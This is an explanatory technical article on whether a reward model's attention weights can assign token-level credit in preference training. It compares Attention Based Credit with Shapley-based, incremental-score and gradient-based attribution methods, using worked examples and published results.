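# Are attention weights faithful enough to assign credit in preference training?

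## How preference training scores a response, and what faithful credit would mean

Preference training is one of the last stages in making a chat assistant. A language model that can already write fluently responds to a large set of prompts, a second model, called the reward model, scores the responses, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring responses more likely. When the scores are based on human judgements, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They can also be based on another AI's judgements. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next token (a word or a piece of a word) given all the text so far.

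A reward model normally returns one number for a whole response. A response of 500 tokens contains 500 decisions, and the number does not show which of them determined it. Working this out is called credit assignment. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes splitting the score among the tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights. This method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes almost no extra compute. Whether it is well founded depends on how closely attention weights track what determined the score, and on whether a training signal needs to track that at all.

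### Fitting a reward model to pairs

Given the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and two responses, "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney", a labeller picks the first. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected such judgements for about 33,000 prompts in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the training target is noisy.

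To build the reward model, developers take a language model and replace its output layer with a linear map to a single number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. They then assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

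Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$ over the pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the Canberra response scores 2 and the Sydney response −1, the model's predicted probability that a labeller prefers Canberra is $\sigma(3)\approx 0.95$, and the loss is about 0.05. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be about 3.05.

The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so scores of 12 and 9 fit the data exactly as well as 2 and −1. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss or any ranking within a prompt. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues set theirs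 by shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The choice of zero could matter a good deal for a method that divides the score into shares, and it becomes important in the later discussion of ABC's optimality proof.

### Training the policy on the score

The usual formulation treats writing a response as a sequence of decisions. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) sets it out in full. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token appended. The reward $r_t$ is zero at every step except the last, where it equals the reward model's score $R$. This is called a sparse reward, while a dense reward is nonzero at many or all tokens.

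Suppose the tokeniser splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra" but keeps "Sydney" whole. Suppose also that the policy always opens with "The capital is", then picks "Can" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40%, and that "berra" follows "Can" with near certainty. (These numbers, like the scores, are invented.)

The reward-to-go is the sum of rewards from the current token to the end, $G_t=\sum_{t'\ge t} r_{t'}$. RLHF normally applies no discount to later rewards, so with a sparse reward $G_t$ is the same at every position and can't distinguish the tokens by itself. For example, all five tokens of the Canberra response have a reward-to-go of 2.

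What separates them is the value function, $V(s_t)$, the reward-to-go that the policy would collect on average if it continued from that state. After "The capital is" the value is $0.6\times 2+0.4\times(-1)=0.8$. Once "Can" is on the page it jumps to 2, and after "Sydney" it would fall to −1. The advantage of a token is how much better it did than was expected at that point:

$$A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

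"Can" has an advantage of 1.2 and "Sydney" one of −1.8. "The", "capital", "is" and "berra" all have an advantage of zero (for "berra", the final score of 2 equals the score already expected). A policy-gradient algorithm raises or lowers the log-probability of each token in proportion to its advantage, so with exact values it would adjust only the one real decision in the response, the choice between "Can" and "Sydney".

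Nobody has exact values, and the main algorithms use different substitutes. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm in the OpenAI work, trains a separate value network to predict the reward-to-go from every prefix and computes each token's advantage from those predictions. The credit therefore differs from token to token, but its accuracy depends on the value network. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested value networks on mathematics problems and found them often inaccurate, and barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. Their rewards came from checking final answers, so the result may not fully apply to chat responses scored by a reward model.

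Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives every token of response $i$ the same advantage:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With three Canberra responses and two Sydney ones, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation about 1.47. Every token of a Canberra response gets 0.82 and every token of a Sydney response gets −1.22, so "The" gets the same credit as "Can". This is a little less crude in practice, because responses in a group often begin alike. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that a shared opening in effect receives the mean reward of all the responses that contain it. Here all five share "The capital is", and the three upward and two downward updates to those words would cancel exactly if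 the responses had equal length. The tokens after the responses diverge are still not distinguished from one another within a response, so "berra" gets the same 0.82 as "Can".

Both algorithms usually come with a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

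The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, which limits how far the policy can exploit errors in the reward model. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO adds it to the loss. The per-token penalty technically makes PPO's reward dense already, but as Chan and colleagues note, it carries no information about how to raise the score.

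### The attention row that feeds the score

A reward model is a transformer, a stack of layers that holds one vector per token position and updates it layer by layer. Attention is the step that moves information between positions. From each position's vector the layer computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value vector $v$ (no relation to the value function above). Position $t$ then receives a weighted mix of the value vectors:

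$$z'_t=\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The $\alpha_{t,i}$ are the attention weights. Each lies between 0 and 1, and the weights in one row (one fixed $t$) add up to 1. If the scaled products $q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d$ for the five tokens of "The capital is Canberra" were 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, their weights would be about 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.21 and 0.56.

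In most reward models, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Developers therefore attach the scoring head to the last position, the only one with access to the entire response. In the final layer, only the last position's row of attention weights affects the score, since nothing downstream uses the other positions' outputs. That makes it the natural row to read when tracing where the score came from. Chan and colleagues use this row, averaging it over the layer's parallel attention heads and rescaling so that the weights on the response's tokens sum to 1.

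The attention row still covers only part of the computation. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analyzing the internals of reward models, decomposes the final vector into the token's initial embedding plus one attention term and one feed-forward term per layer. A 32-layer model therefore has 65 terms, each with its own contribution to the score, and last-layer attention is one of them. Within that term, an attention weight only scales a value vector. If that vector has no component in the direction the scoring head measures, even a weight of 0.56 adds nothing to the score.

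### Faithful to what?

The standard terms come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which a model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An attention map that peaks on "Canberra" is highly plausible because anyone who knows the answer would have highlighted the same word. But it could still be quite unfaithful, because the reward model might have scored the response on its length or confident tone.

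Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who could judge it would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also distinguish faithfulness from usefulness, using a made-up system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions but describe nothing about the model's reasoning. They think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation simplifies, and that we should therefore ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given purpose.

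Researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly, so they test faithfulness with proxies, such as replacing the attention weights or deleting tokens and checking how the output changes. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions, their results can vary with the task and the model, and validation remains an open problem.

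For credit assignment there is a further difficulty, which is that two different things could be the target.

One quantity to assign credit for is the reward model's score. The response is fixed, and the task is to find which tokens raised or lowered the score. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) defines the effect of token $i$ as the original score minus the score after that token is replaced with a null token (in practice the padding token), $\mathcal I_i = R(E)-R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing})$, where $E$ is the response as the reward model receives it. A measure of how much a token raised or lowered a model's output is called an attribution.

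The other target is the policy's choice, so credit goes to the decisions that changed the policy's expected reward. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines a token's ideal credit as the value after the token minus the value before it, counting the final reward as the value after the last token. Summed over a response, these differences equal $R-V_0$, the reward minus the expected reward at the start. In the running example, the sum is $2-0.8=1.2$, and all of it belongs to "Can".

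The two targets differ at "berra". Blanking it out leaves the reward model with "The capital is Can", which is barely an answer, so the score might drop from 2 to −0.5. Blanking out "Can" leaves "The capital is berra", which is still half recognisable. A faithful explanation of the score would then put most of the weight on "berra", even though the policy had no real choice there. The next table compares the candidate signals. Its last two columns are illustrative, and the others follow from the numbers above.

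| Token | Reward-to-go | Advantage from exact values | GRPO advantage | Attention share | Score lost when blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| capital | 2 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| is | 2 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Can | 2 | 1.2 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 1.0 |
| berra | 2 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.5 |

The credit for "berra" is zero whatever the scores are. The value before a token is the average of the values after each possible token, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so a token with probability 1 cannot change it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) reaches the same conclusion with a different method. It multiplies the return by $1-\pi(a\mid s)/h(a\mid s,R)$, where $h$ is the probability that the policy took action $a$ given the return it received. If $\pi$ is 0.999, the factor is at most 0.001, because $h$ cannot exceed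 1.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. Suppose the policy sometimes opens with "Although Sydney is larger," and then almost always names Canberra. Choosing "Although" would raise the expected reward considerably, but deleting it from the finished response might hardly change the score.

Forced or nearly forced tokens seem to be common, at least in mathematical reasoning. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution, which is higher when more tokens are plausible, and found it low for most tokens and high for a minority that act as forks in the reasoning. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of solving the problem. Even a high-entropy choice can leave the outcome unchanged, as when "company" competes with "company's", an example from *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025). The proportions are less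 clear in ordinary chat, where much of the score may depend on tone and format.

Reinforcement learning has no agreed definition of credit. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli et al., 2023) reviews several measures of an action's influence without choosing one. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, warns against combining predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into a single number called "credit". The distinction matters for ABC because even a perfectly faithful attention map would explain only the score, and explaining the policy's choices takes a further step. The training algorithm may supply part of that step, since a reward given at "berra" also counts towards the reward-to-go of the earlier token "Can".

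## The case for using the reward model's attention

Ordinary RLHF uses one number from the reward model and discards everything else the model computed, which Chan and colleagues consider wasteful. In most reinforcement learning, the reward comes from an environment, such as a video game, that returns only a number. A reward model is a neural network that the developers run themselves, so they can also read its intermediate values, including the attention weights. Chan and colleagues treat these weights as a feature attribution. They argue that if the weights indicate which tokens the model focuses on when it makes its prediction, tokens with more weight should receive more of the reward.

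The forward pass that produces the reward model's score already computes the attention weights. Most earlier methods of splitting a reward first trained a separate model to work out the split, and human feedback on each step of a response takes a lot of annotators' time. Because attention adds so little work, it is worth using if it does better than the other options that add almost none, which are leaving the reward at the end or spreading it evenly, even if more accurate attribution methods exist. Chan and colleagues did not directly test whether the weights reflect what determined the score, so their evidence for using attention is how well the policies trained.

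### Turning an attention row into token rewards

The policy first writes a complete response and the reward model scores it. ABC then reads the final-layer attention row described in the previous section. The choice of layer and the plain average over heads are judgement calls. Chan and colleagues consider the last layer the most relevant to the prediction, and they leave open whether particular heads or layers would work better. They rescale the weights because the row also covers the prompt, which the policy did not write. With $\alpha_t$ for the rescaled weight of token $t$, $R$ for the score and $T$ for the last token, the reward for each token is

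$$\hat r_t=\beta\,\alpha_t R+(1-\beta)\,R\,\mathbb 1[t=T]$$

where $\mathbb 1[t=T]$ equals 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere. The parameter $\beta$ runs from 0, which gives the ordinary sparse reward, to 1, which pays out everything by attention. The rewards add up to $R$ whatever $\beta$ is.

Suppose the reward model gives "The capital is Canberra" a score of 2, and half of the attention row falls on the prompt. The other half might divide as follows.

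| Token | Raw weight | Share after rescaling | Reward, β = 1 | Reward, β = 0.5 | Reward-to-go, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.038 | 0.076 | 0.152 | 0.076 | 2.000 |
| capital | 0.038 | 0.076 | 0.152 | 0.076 | 1.848 |
| is | 0.038 | 0.076 | 0.152 | 0.076 | 1.696 |
| Can | 0.104 | 0.208 | 0.416 | 0.208 | 1.544 |
| berra | 0.282 | 0.564 | 1.128 | 1.564 | 1.128 |

More than half of the reward goes to "berra", but the reward-to-go at "Can" is still 1.544 because it includes the 1.128 assigned to "berra". If the response were "The capital is Sydney", with a score of −1 and attention shares of, say, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, "Sydney" would get −0.7 and the first three tokens would each get −0.1, whereas the same three tokens get small positive rewards in the Canberra response.

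The rest of the pipeline, including the KL penalty, stays the same. Chan and colleagues only had to make a small change to an open-source PPO trainer so that it accepts a list of per-token rewards instead of a single number. They also offer a proof, which a later section examines, that any policy that is optimal for the ABC reward is optimal for the original one. They therefore did not expect large gains in final performance, but they did expect faster, steadier training and perhaps a better local optimum, since gradient methods rarely find the global one.

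### What the training runs found

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with the usual sparse reward and with a uniform split, which gives each token an equal share of the score. The total reward, the KL target and the PPO settings were the same for each method within a task. They used three tasks:

- In the first, GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews. The reward came from a second GPT-2 trained on the IMDb database of 50,000 reviews labelled positive or negative.
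- In the second, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Its reward model had trained on human comparisons of summaries.
- In the third, a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model answered single requests from Anthropic's helpfulness data. A 3-billion-parameter model supplied the score.

The results below are average rewards with 95% confidence intervals.

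| Task | Sparse | Uniform | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

These are averages over the course of training, so a method that improves faster has a higher figure even if the others catch up. Speed was a large part of ABC's advantage on film reviews, where it matched the sparse runs' best reward in fewer than half as many steps. It also appeared to settle at a higher reward.

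An even split contains no information about which tokens mattered, so the uniform column helps separate the effect of attention from the effect of giving the reward earlier. In dialogue, the uniform split gained 0.66 over the sparse reward and ABC gained 0.77, so about 86% of ABC's improvement was available without using attention. ABC's lead of 0.11 is small, although the intervals do not overlap. On summaries, all three intervals overlap, so it's hard to conclude anything. On film reviews, however, the uniform split did worse than the sparse reward, and ABC clearly beat both.

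The film-review task is therefore the main evidence that attention picks out useful tokens, but it is also the task least like preference training. Its reward model is a sentiment classifier, and the reward is the classifier's raw output for "positive" minus its raw output for "negative". A few words such as "wonderful" can determine the sentiment of a review, whereas the helpfulness of an answer may depend on much of the text. The reward also has a natural zero, where the two outputs are equal, while the zero of a Bradley-Terry reward model is arbitrary.

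Even there, the comparison doesn't rule out that ABC succeeds partly because of when it gives reward. Attention weights might, for instance, be higher towards the end of a response, which would make ABC a compromise between the uniform and the sparse reward. Shuffling the weights among the tokens would have helped to test this. Chan and colleagues did not report such a test, but they ran a related one, in which they replaced the reward model's attention with the policy's own. They expected this version to do worse than ABC but thought it might help a little, because a capable language model should give less weight to prepositions and filler words. They tried both averaging the policy's attention over the whole generation and using only the row for the final prediction. On film reviews, both variants looked slightly better than the uniform split and about level with the sparse reward, with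 a lot of overlap between runs. So the reward model's attention seemed to contribute something that generic attention lacks, at least on this task.

The other experiments on film reviews varied $\beta$ and the length of the text. Over ten random seeds, the average reward rose steadily as $\beta$ increased, and any value above 0.1 gave a statistically significant improvement over the sparse reward. The best setting may have been $\beta=1$, which the optimality proof does not cover.

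For the length test, Chan and colleagues forced the reviews into ranges from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. Training with the sparse reward became less stable as the reviews got longer, and runs often reached a good policy and then lost it. The successful runs did about as well as those with shorter reviews, so the failures pulled down the average. Training stayed stable with all the dense rewards, including the uniform split. Chan and colleagues did not search extensively for better settings, and they say that other settings might have prevented some of the failures.

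The way PPO estimates advantages helps to explain why a dense reward can be steadier even when it says nothing about which tokens mattered. In the form most implementations use, the estimate for token $t$ is a weighted sum of one-step surprises, where each surprise $\delta_t$ is the advantage from the previous section computed with the value network's predictions:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k\ge0}\lambda^k\delta_{t+k}$$

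A common value for $\lambda$ is 0.95. Early in training, the value network predicts poorly. If its predictions are all zero, a sparse reward produces a prediction error only at the last token. For a token 100 positions earlier, that error is weighted by $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. Early tokens therefore get almost no signal until the value network has learned to predict the score from a partial response. With a dense reward, every token has some reward nearby.

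Chan and colleagues also attribute part of ABC's advantage to less noisy targets for the value network, whose loss in the dialogue task was much lower with ABC than with the sparse reward. Some of that difference may arise because ABC's targets are smaller, and smaller targets tend to produce smaller squared errors. In the Canberra example, the sparse reward-to-go is 2 at every token, while under ABC it falls from 2 to 1.128.

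Chan and colleagues found that ABC had the higher reward at almost every level of KL divergence, so its advantage does not seem to come from moving the policy further from its starting point. They also compared the finished dialogue models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges pairs of responses. The judge preferred ABC's response to that of the sparse-reward model 69.32 ± 1.62% of the time. This result is the closest to what preference training is for, but the comparison left out the uniform split. Since that split achieved most of the reward gain in dialogue, it might have achieved much of this advantage too.

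### Limits that Chan and colleagues acknowledge

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the total score. If "The capital is Canberra, you idiot" scores 1 and the insult draws 40% of the attention, the insult gets a reward of 0.4. Chan and colleagues argue that the error will be small because a response with both good and bad parts should score near zero. This is true only if zero lies between the scores of good and bad responses. As the previous section explained, the reward model's training doesn't ensure that, and the published settings for all three tasks leave score normalisation off. Chan and colleagues suggest that DeepLIFT, an attribution method that detects negative as well as positive contributions, might give more informative rewards, though it requires much more computation.

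The policy and the reward model must also share a tokeniser. If the reward model splits "Canberra" into "Canb" and "erra", its attention weights do not line up with the policy's tokens, "Can" and "berra". Developers who build both models can plan for this, but the requirement rules out many publicly available reward models unless someone designs a way to map rewards between tokenisers.

Because ABC raises the measured reward more efficiently, it could also worsen over-optimisation, in which the policy learns to exploit errors in the reward model. Chan and colleagues saw no more over-optimisation than with the sparse reward, but they say they did not explore the question fully. They describe the dialogue experiment as a proof of concept, and it was small by industry standards. To fit the models on a single 48 GB graphics card, they compressed the weights to 4 bits and trained only small added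 components.

### Attention as credit in other settings

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses attention to assign credit, but in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The starting model judges which of two responses is better, answering only "A" or "B". The last-layer attention from that one-token answer to each response token, averaged over heads, determines how much the token counts in training. The method beat SimPO, a strong variant of DPO, by up to 4% on AlpacaEval.

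The raw weights needed a correction. In one model, the first token of a response received 12.55% of the attention on average and the second only 3.35%, although the opening words usually mattered little. Huang and colleagues therefore reset the first token to the average weight. The highest-weighted tokens then included many judgement words, such as "True", "No" and "Negative". Because the weights sum to 1 within each response, any token in a very short answer will have a high weight however the model distributes its attention, so the ranking is weak evidence that the model picks out the words that matter, even though these words seem sensible.

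The idea appeared earlier in games and robot control. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to break an episode's total reward into rewards for each step, and suggested that its attention could help identify the steps that mattered. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, took attention weights from a model that predicts what will happen next in the environment, on the assumption that the moments useful for prediction are also the ones a human judge would notice. They used these weights more cautiously, adding a loss term that pulls the learned rewards towards an attention-based split but still lets the preference data move them away from it. On a set of simulated manipulation tasks, their method reached a success rate of at least 80%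 with as little as half the feedback that other methods needed.

Ferret, Marinier and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, checked attention against a known answer. In their method, SECRET, a transformer reads an agent's observations and actions and predicts whether the reward at each step is positive, negative or zero. Its attention weights on earlier steps serve as the credit. They tested it in a grid game where prizes pay +1 if the agent has already activated every switch and −1 if it hasn't, so they knew which earlier steps made a positive reward possible. When they counted every weight above 0.2 as credit, an average of 96% of the credited steps were switch activations, and the credited steps included 94% of all activations. Agents given an extra reward based on this credit learned faster, even in larger mazes and with the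 controls inverted.

This is good evidence that attention can identify the real causes of a reward, but Ferret and colleagues set up the task to make that likely. Their transformer has one attention layer with one head. They also limited its input to the 3-by-3 area around the agent, because a model given the full state has little need for earlier steps and tends to attend mostly to the current one. Reward models for chat often have dozens of layers. By the last one, the vector at "berra" already contains information from earlier positions, so a high weight there may reflect information about the whole sentence stored at that position.

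*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (Holmes and Chi, 2025) introduces ARES, which assigns credit using the value vectors and the rest of the network as well as the attention weights. Holmes and Chi train a transformer, again with one layer and one head, to predict an episode's total reward. To get the credit for step $t$, they set every entry in the last attention row to zero except the one for that step, then run the rest of the network as usual. This changes the row's output from $\sum_i\alpha_i v_i$ to $\alpha_t v_t$. A step with a high weight can then get little credit if its value vector is uninformative, and a step can get negative credit. Neither is possible under ABC when the score is positive. However, the credits no longer have to add up to the total reward.

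Holmes and Chi tested ARES in 13 combinations of environment and learning algorithm, with the reward withheld until the end of each episode. When the transformer had learned from the training history of a successful agent, the resulting rewards worked very well in ten combinations, with agents coming fairly close to what they achieved with the true step-by-step rewards. When it had learned from small sets of random behaviour, ARES beat the delayed reward in seven combinations, roughly matched it in four and did worse in two. Holmes and Chi can't fully explain the pattern. For example, ARES did well on one simulated walking robot and poorly on another of the same dimensionality. They offer no theoretical guarantee for the method and say that only the practical results justify it. They also warn that if a step before the goal gets a positive reward by mistake, the agent may return to it repeatedly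 and never finish.

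## The case for attributing the reward score directly

ABC uses the reward model's attention weights as a stand-in for each token's effect on the score. Anyone who can run the reward model can measure that effect by changing the response and scoring it again. If removing a word lowers the score by 2, the word was in an obvious sense worth 2 points, whatever its attention weight.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SCAR* for attributing the reward score directly, and they object to ABC on three grounds. First, attention wasn't designed to allocate credit, and no theorem guarantees that its weights divide credit fairly. Second, the last layer's weights don't capture much of the processing behind the score, which happens in earlier layers. Third, attention weights can't be negative, so ABC can't penalise a bad phrase in a good response.

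Cao and colleagues give the example of a film review that calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but ends by praising "a deeply powerful and moving story". The sentiment model scored it at about 10. ABC assigned a large share of this score to the final full stop and almost nothing to the earlier words. Their proposed method assigned 4.0 to "moving" and negative credit to several words in the opening clause. This is a single example that they chose, but crediting the full stop is a plausible failure for ABC because it uses only the last layer, where a late position can hold information about the whole sentence.

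The objection about layers is probably the strongest. In a 32-layer reward model, last-layer attention is only one of the 65 terms that make up the score, whereas changing the text can affect all of them. The other two objections also apply to some of the proposed alternatives to attention.

A toy reward makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose a reward model scores film reviews for positive sentiment, and the policy writes the two-word review "Not good". Blanking out one or both words gives these scores:

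| Text scored | Score |
|---|---|
| both words blank | 0 |
| "Not" alone | −0.5 |
| "good" alone | 2.0 |
| "Not good" | −1.5 |

"Good" raises the score by 2 on its own but lowers it by 1 after "Not". Because the words interact, "Good" has no single effect for an attribution method to find.

### Averaging over subsets of the text

SCAR stands for Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are pieces of the response. Imagine that the pieces appear one at a time, in random order, on an otherwise blank page, and that the reward model rescores the page each time. A piece's Shapley value is the average change in score when it appears, taken over all possible orders:

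$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $P$ is the set of all $N$ pieces and $v(S)$ is the score when only the pieces in $S$ are visible. In the toy example there are two orders. "Not" changes the score by −0.5 if it appears first and by −3.5 if it appears second, so its value is −2. "Good" changes it by 2 or by −1, so its value is 0.5.

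The two values add up to −1.5, the score of the full review. Shapley values always add up to the full text's score here because SCAR defines the score of the empty page as zero. Pieces with identical contributions also get identical credit, and a piece that never changes the score gets none. Only the Shapley value satisfies all these properties together with a linearity condition, and Cao and colleagues find that attention lacks this theoretical guarantee. However, the guarantee is only that $v$ is divided fairly, and $v$ is only as meaningful as the scores of half-blank texts.

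SCAR cuts the response into pieces. Very short responses can use single tokens, medium ones use phrases from a grammatical parser, and long ones use whole sentences. SCAR replaces absent pieces with blank spaces. Each piece's value becomes a reward at its last token, and a mixing parameter, which works like ABC's $\beta$, can keep part of the score at the end of the response.

The exact calculation requires scoring all $2^N$ subsets of the $N$ pieces. For the 53-token summaries in one of SCAR's experiments, this would be about nine quadrillion scores. SCAR therefore uses Owen values, which treat the pieces as members of groups and consider only the orders in which each group's members appear together. The number of scores then grows with $N^2$. Even so, 1,000 training steps with a 1-billion-parameter policy took 48 GPU-hours when the pieces were tokens and 7 when they were phrases.

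Owen values can differ from Shapley values because they depend partly on how a parser groups the words. Suppose a score is 1 if at least two of three words are present and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each word's Shapley value is one third. If the parser groups the first two words, they have Owen values of one half each and the third word has a value of zero, because the group scores 1 with or without it.

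Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, start from similar calculations. They use two standard explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, which both approximate the reward model near one response with a simple additive formula:

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i}\phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if a mask replaces it. The software scores many masked copies of the response and chooses the $\phi_i$ that best reproduce those scores. SHAP weights the copies so that the fitted $\phi_i$ are Shapley values. LIME gives more weight to copies that are close to the original.

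Koo and colleagues then depart from SCAR. They pass the fitted numbers through a softmax, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1, and multiply each share by the score. They regard explanation methods as noisy, so they don't rely on one alone. The final reward is a weighted mix of the SHAP version, the LIME version, ABC's attention version and the original score, or a subset of these.

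Bayesian optimisation chooses the mixing weights. It fits a statistical model of how the weights affect the outcome and uses this model to decide which weights to try next. It runs 25 trials, the first five with weights spread evenly over the possible range. Each trial trains the policy on 80 samples and records the average reward on held-out prompts. The researchers then train a new policy with the best weights.

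Getting token rewards this way takes a lot of computation. By the researchers' upper bound, explaining a response of $k$ tokens takes on the order of $k^2$ passes through the reward model, or 10,000 passes for 100 tokens, and the trials add to that. The search also selects for validation reward, which is a reasonable goal but doesn't necessarily reflect how accurately the mix explains the score.

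### Scoring the response as it grows

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use a much cheaper measurement. Each token's credit is the change in score when the policy adds it:

$$\tilde r_t=R(x,y_{\le t})-R(x,y_{\le t-1})$$

For "Not good", the score goes from 0 to −0.5 and then to −1.5, so "Not" gets −0.5 and "good" gets −1.

Attributing the reward score directly takes almost no extra compute. A reward model's vector at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so one ordinary forward pass produces a vector for every partial response. RED applies the existing scoring head to these vectors and takes the difference between neighbouring scores, which needs only a few lines of code. Attention weights therefore have hardly any advantage in compute or ease of implementation.

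The intermediate terms cancel in the sum, so the credits add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone. Any constant added to all of a prompt's scores also drops out of the credits. This is an advantage over ABC, since preference training leaves that constant undetermined. SCAR falls between the two. It fixes the empty page at zero, so adding a constant $c$ to every other score gives each of the $N$ pieces an extra $c/N$.

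RED's formula also resembles the ideal credit for the policy's choices, which is the value after a token minus the value before it. The two would match if the score of an unfinished response equalled the average final score the policy would go on to get. But preference training only fits the scores of finished responses, so it doesn't push intermediate scores towards that average. In the earlier Canberra example, if the reward model gave −0.5 to "The capital is Can", RED would give "berra" a credit of 2.5, even though the policy was nearly certain to write it.

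### One backward pass

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* introduces Process-to-Token (P2T), which defines a token's influence as the drop in score when a null token replaces it, a measure usually called leave-one-out. "Not good" scores −1.5. The score is 2 when "Not" is replaced and −0.5 when "good" is replaced, so the influence of "Not" is −1.5 − 2 = −3.5 and that of "good" is −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1.

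Measuring this directly takes one extra pass through the reward model per token. P2T replaces these passes with an estimate from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the model's input) changes:

$$\mathcal I_i\approx \nabla_{e_i}R(E)^{\top}(e_i-e_\varnothing)$$

The vector $e_i-e_\varnothing$ is the step from the null token's embedding to the real token's. One backward pass gives the gradients for all tokens, so the calculation takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the response is.

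P2T's developers designed it for reasoning problems, where a process reward model scores each step of a solution. The method turns the influences into shares and adds a bonus in proportion to them. For token $i$ in a step with score $R_s$, the reward is

$$R_s+\eta\,w_iR_s,\qquad w_i=\frac{|\mathcal I_i|}{\sum_j|\mathcal I_j|}$$

with $\eta=0.5$ by default. GRPO then adds this reward to the advantage it has already computed for the whole response. The first term gives every token in the step the full score, which limits the damage from noisy influence estimates. It also means that attribution has only a modest effect on any one token. In a 20-token step with equal influences, each token gets $1.025R_s$, and even a token responsible for all the influence would get only $1.5R_s$.

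*Grad2Reward* (2026) applies a similar calculation to a language model that acts as a judge. It takes the gradient of the log-probability of the judge's decision token, multiplies it by each response token's embedding, and passes the results through a softmax. Multiplying by the embedding itself is equivalent to using a vector of zeros as the null token.

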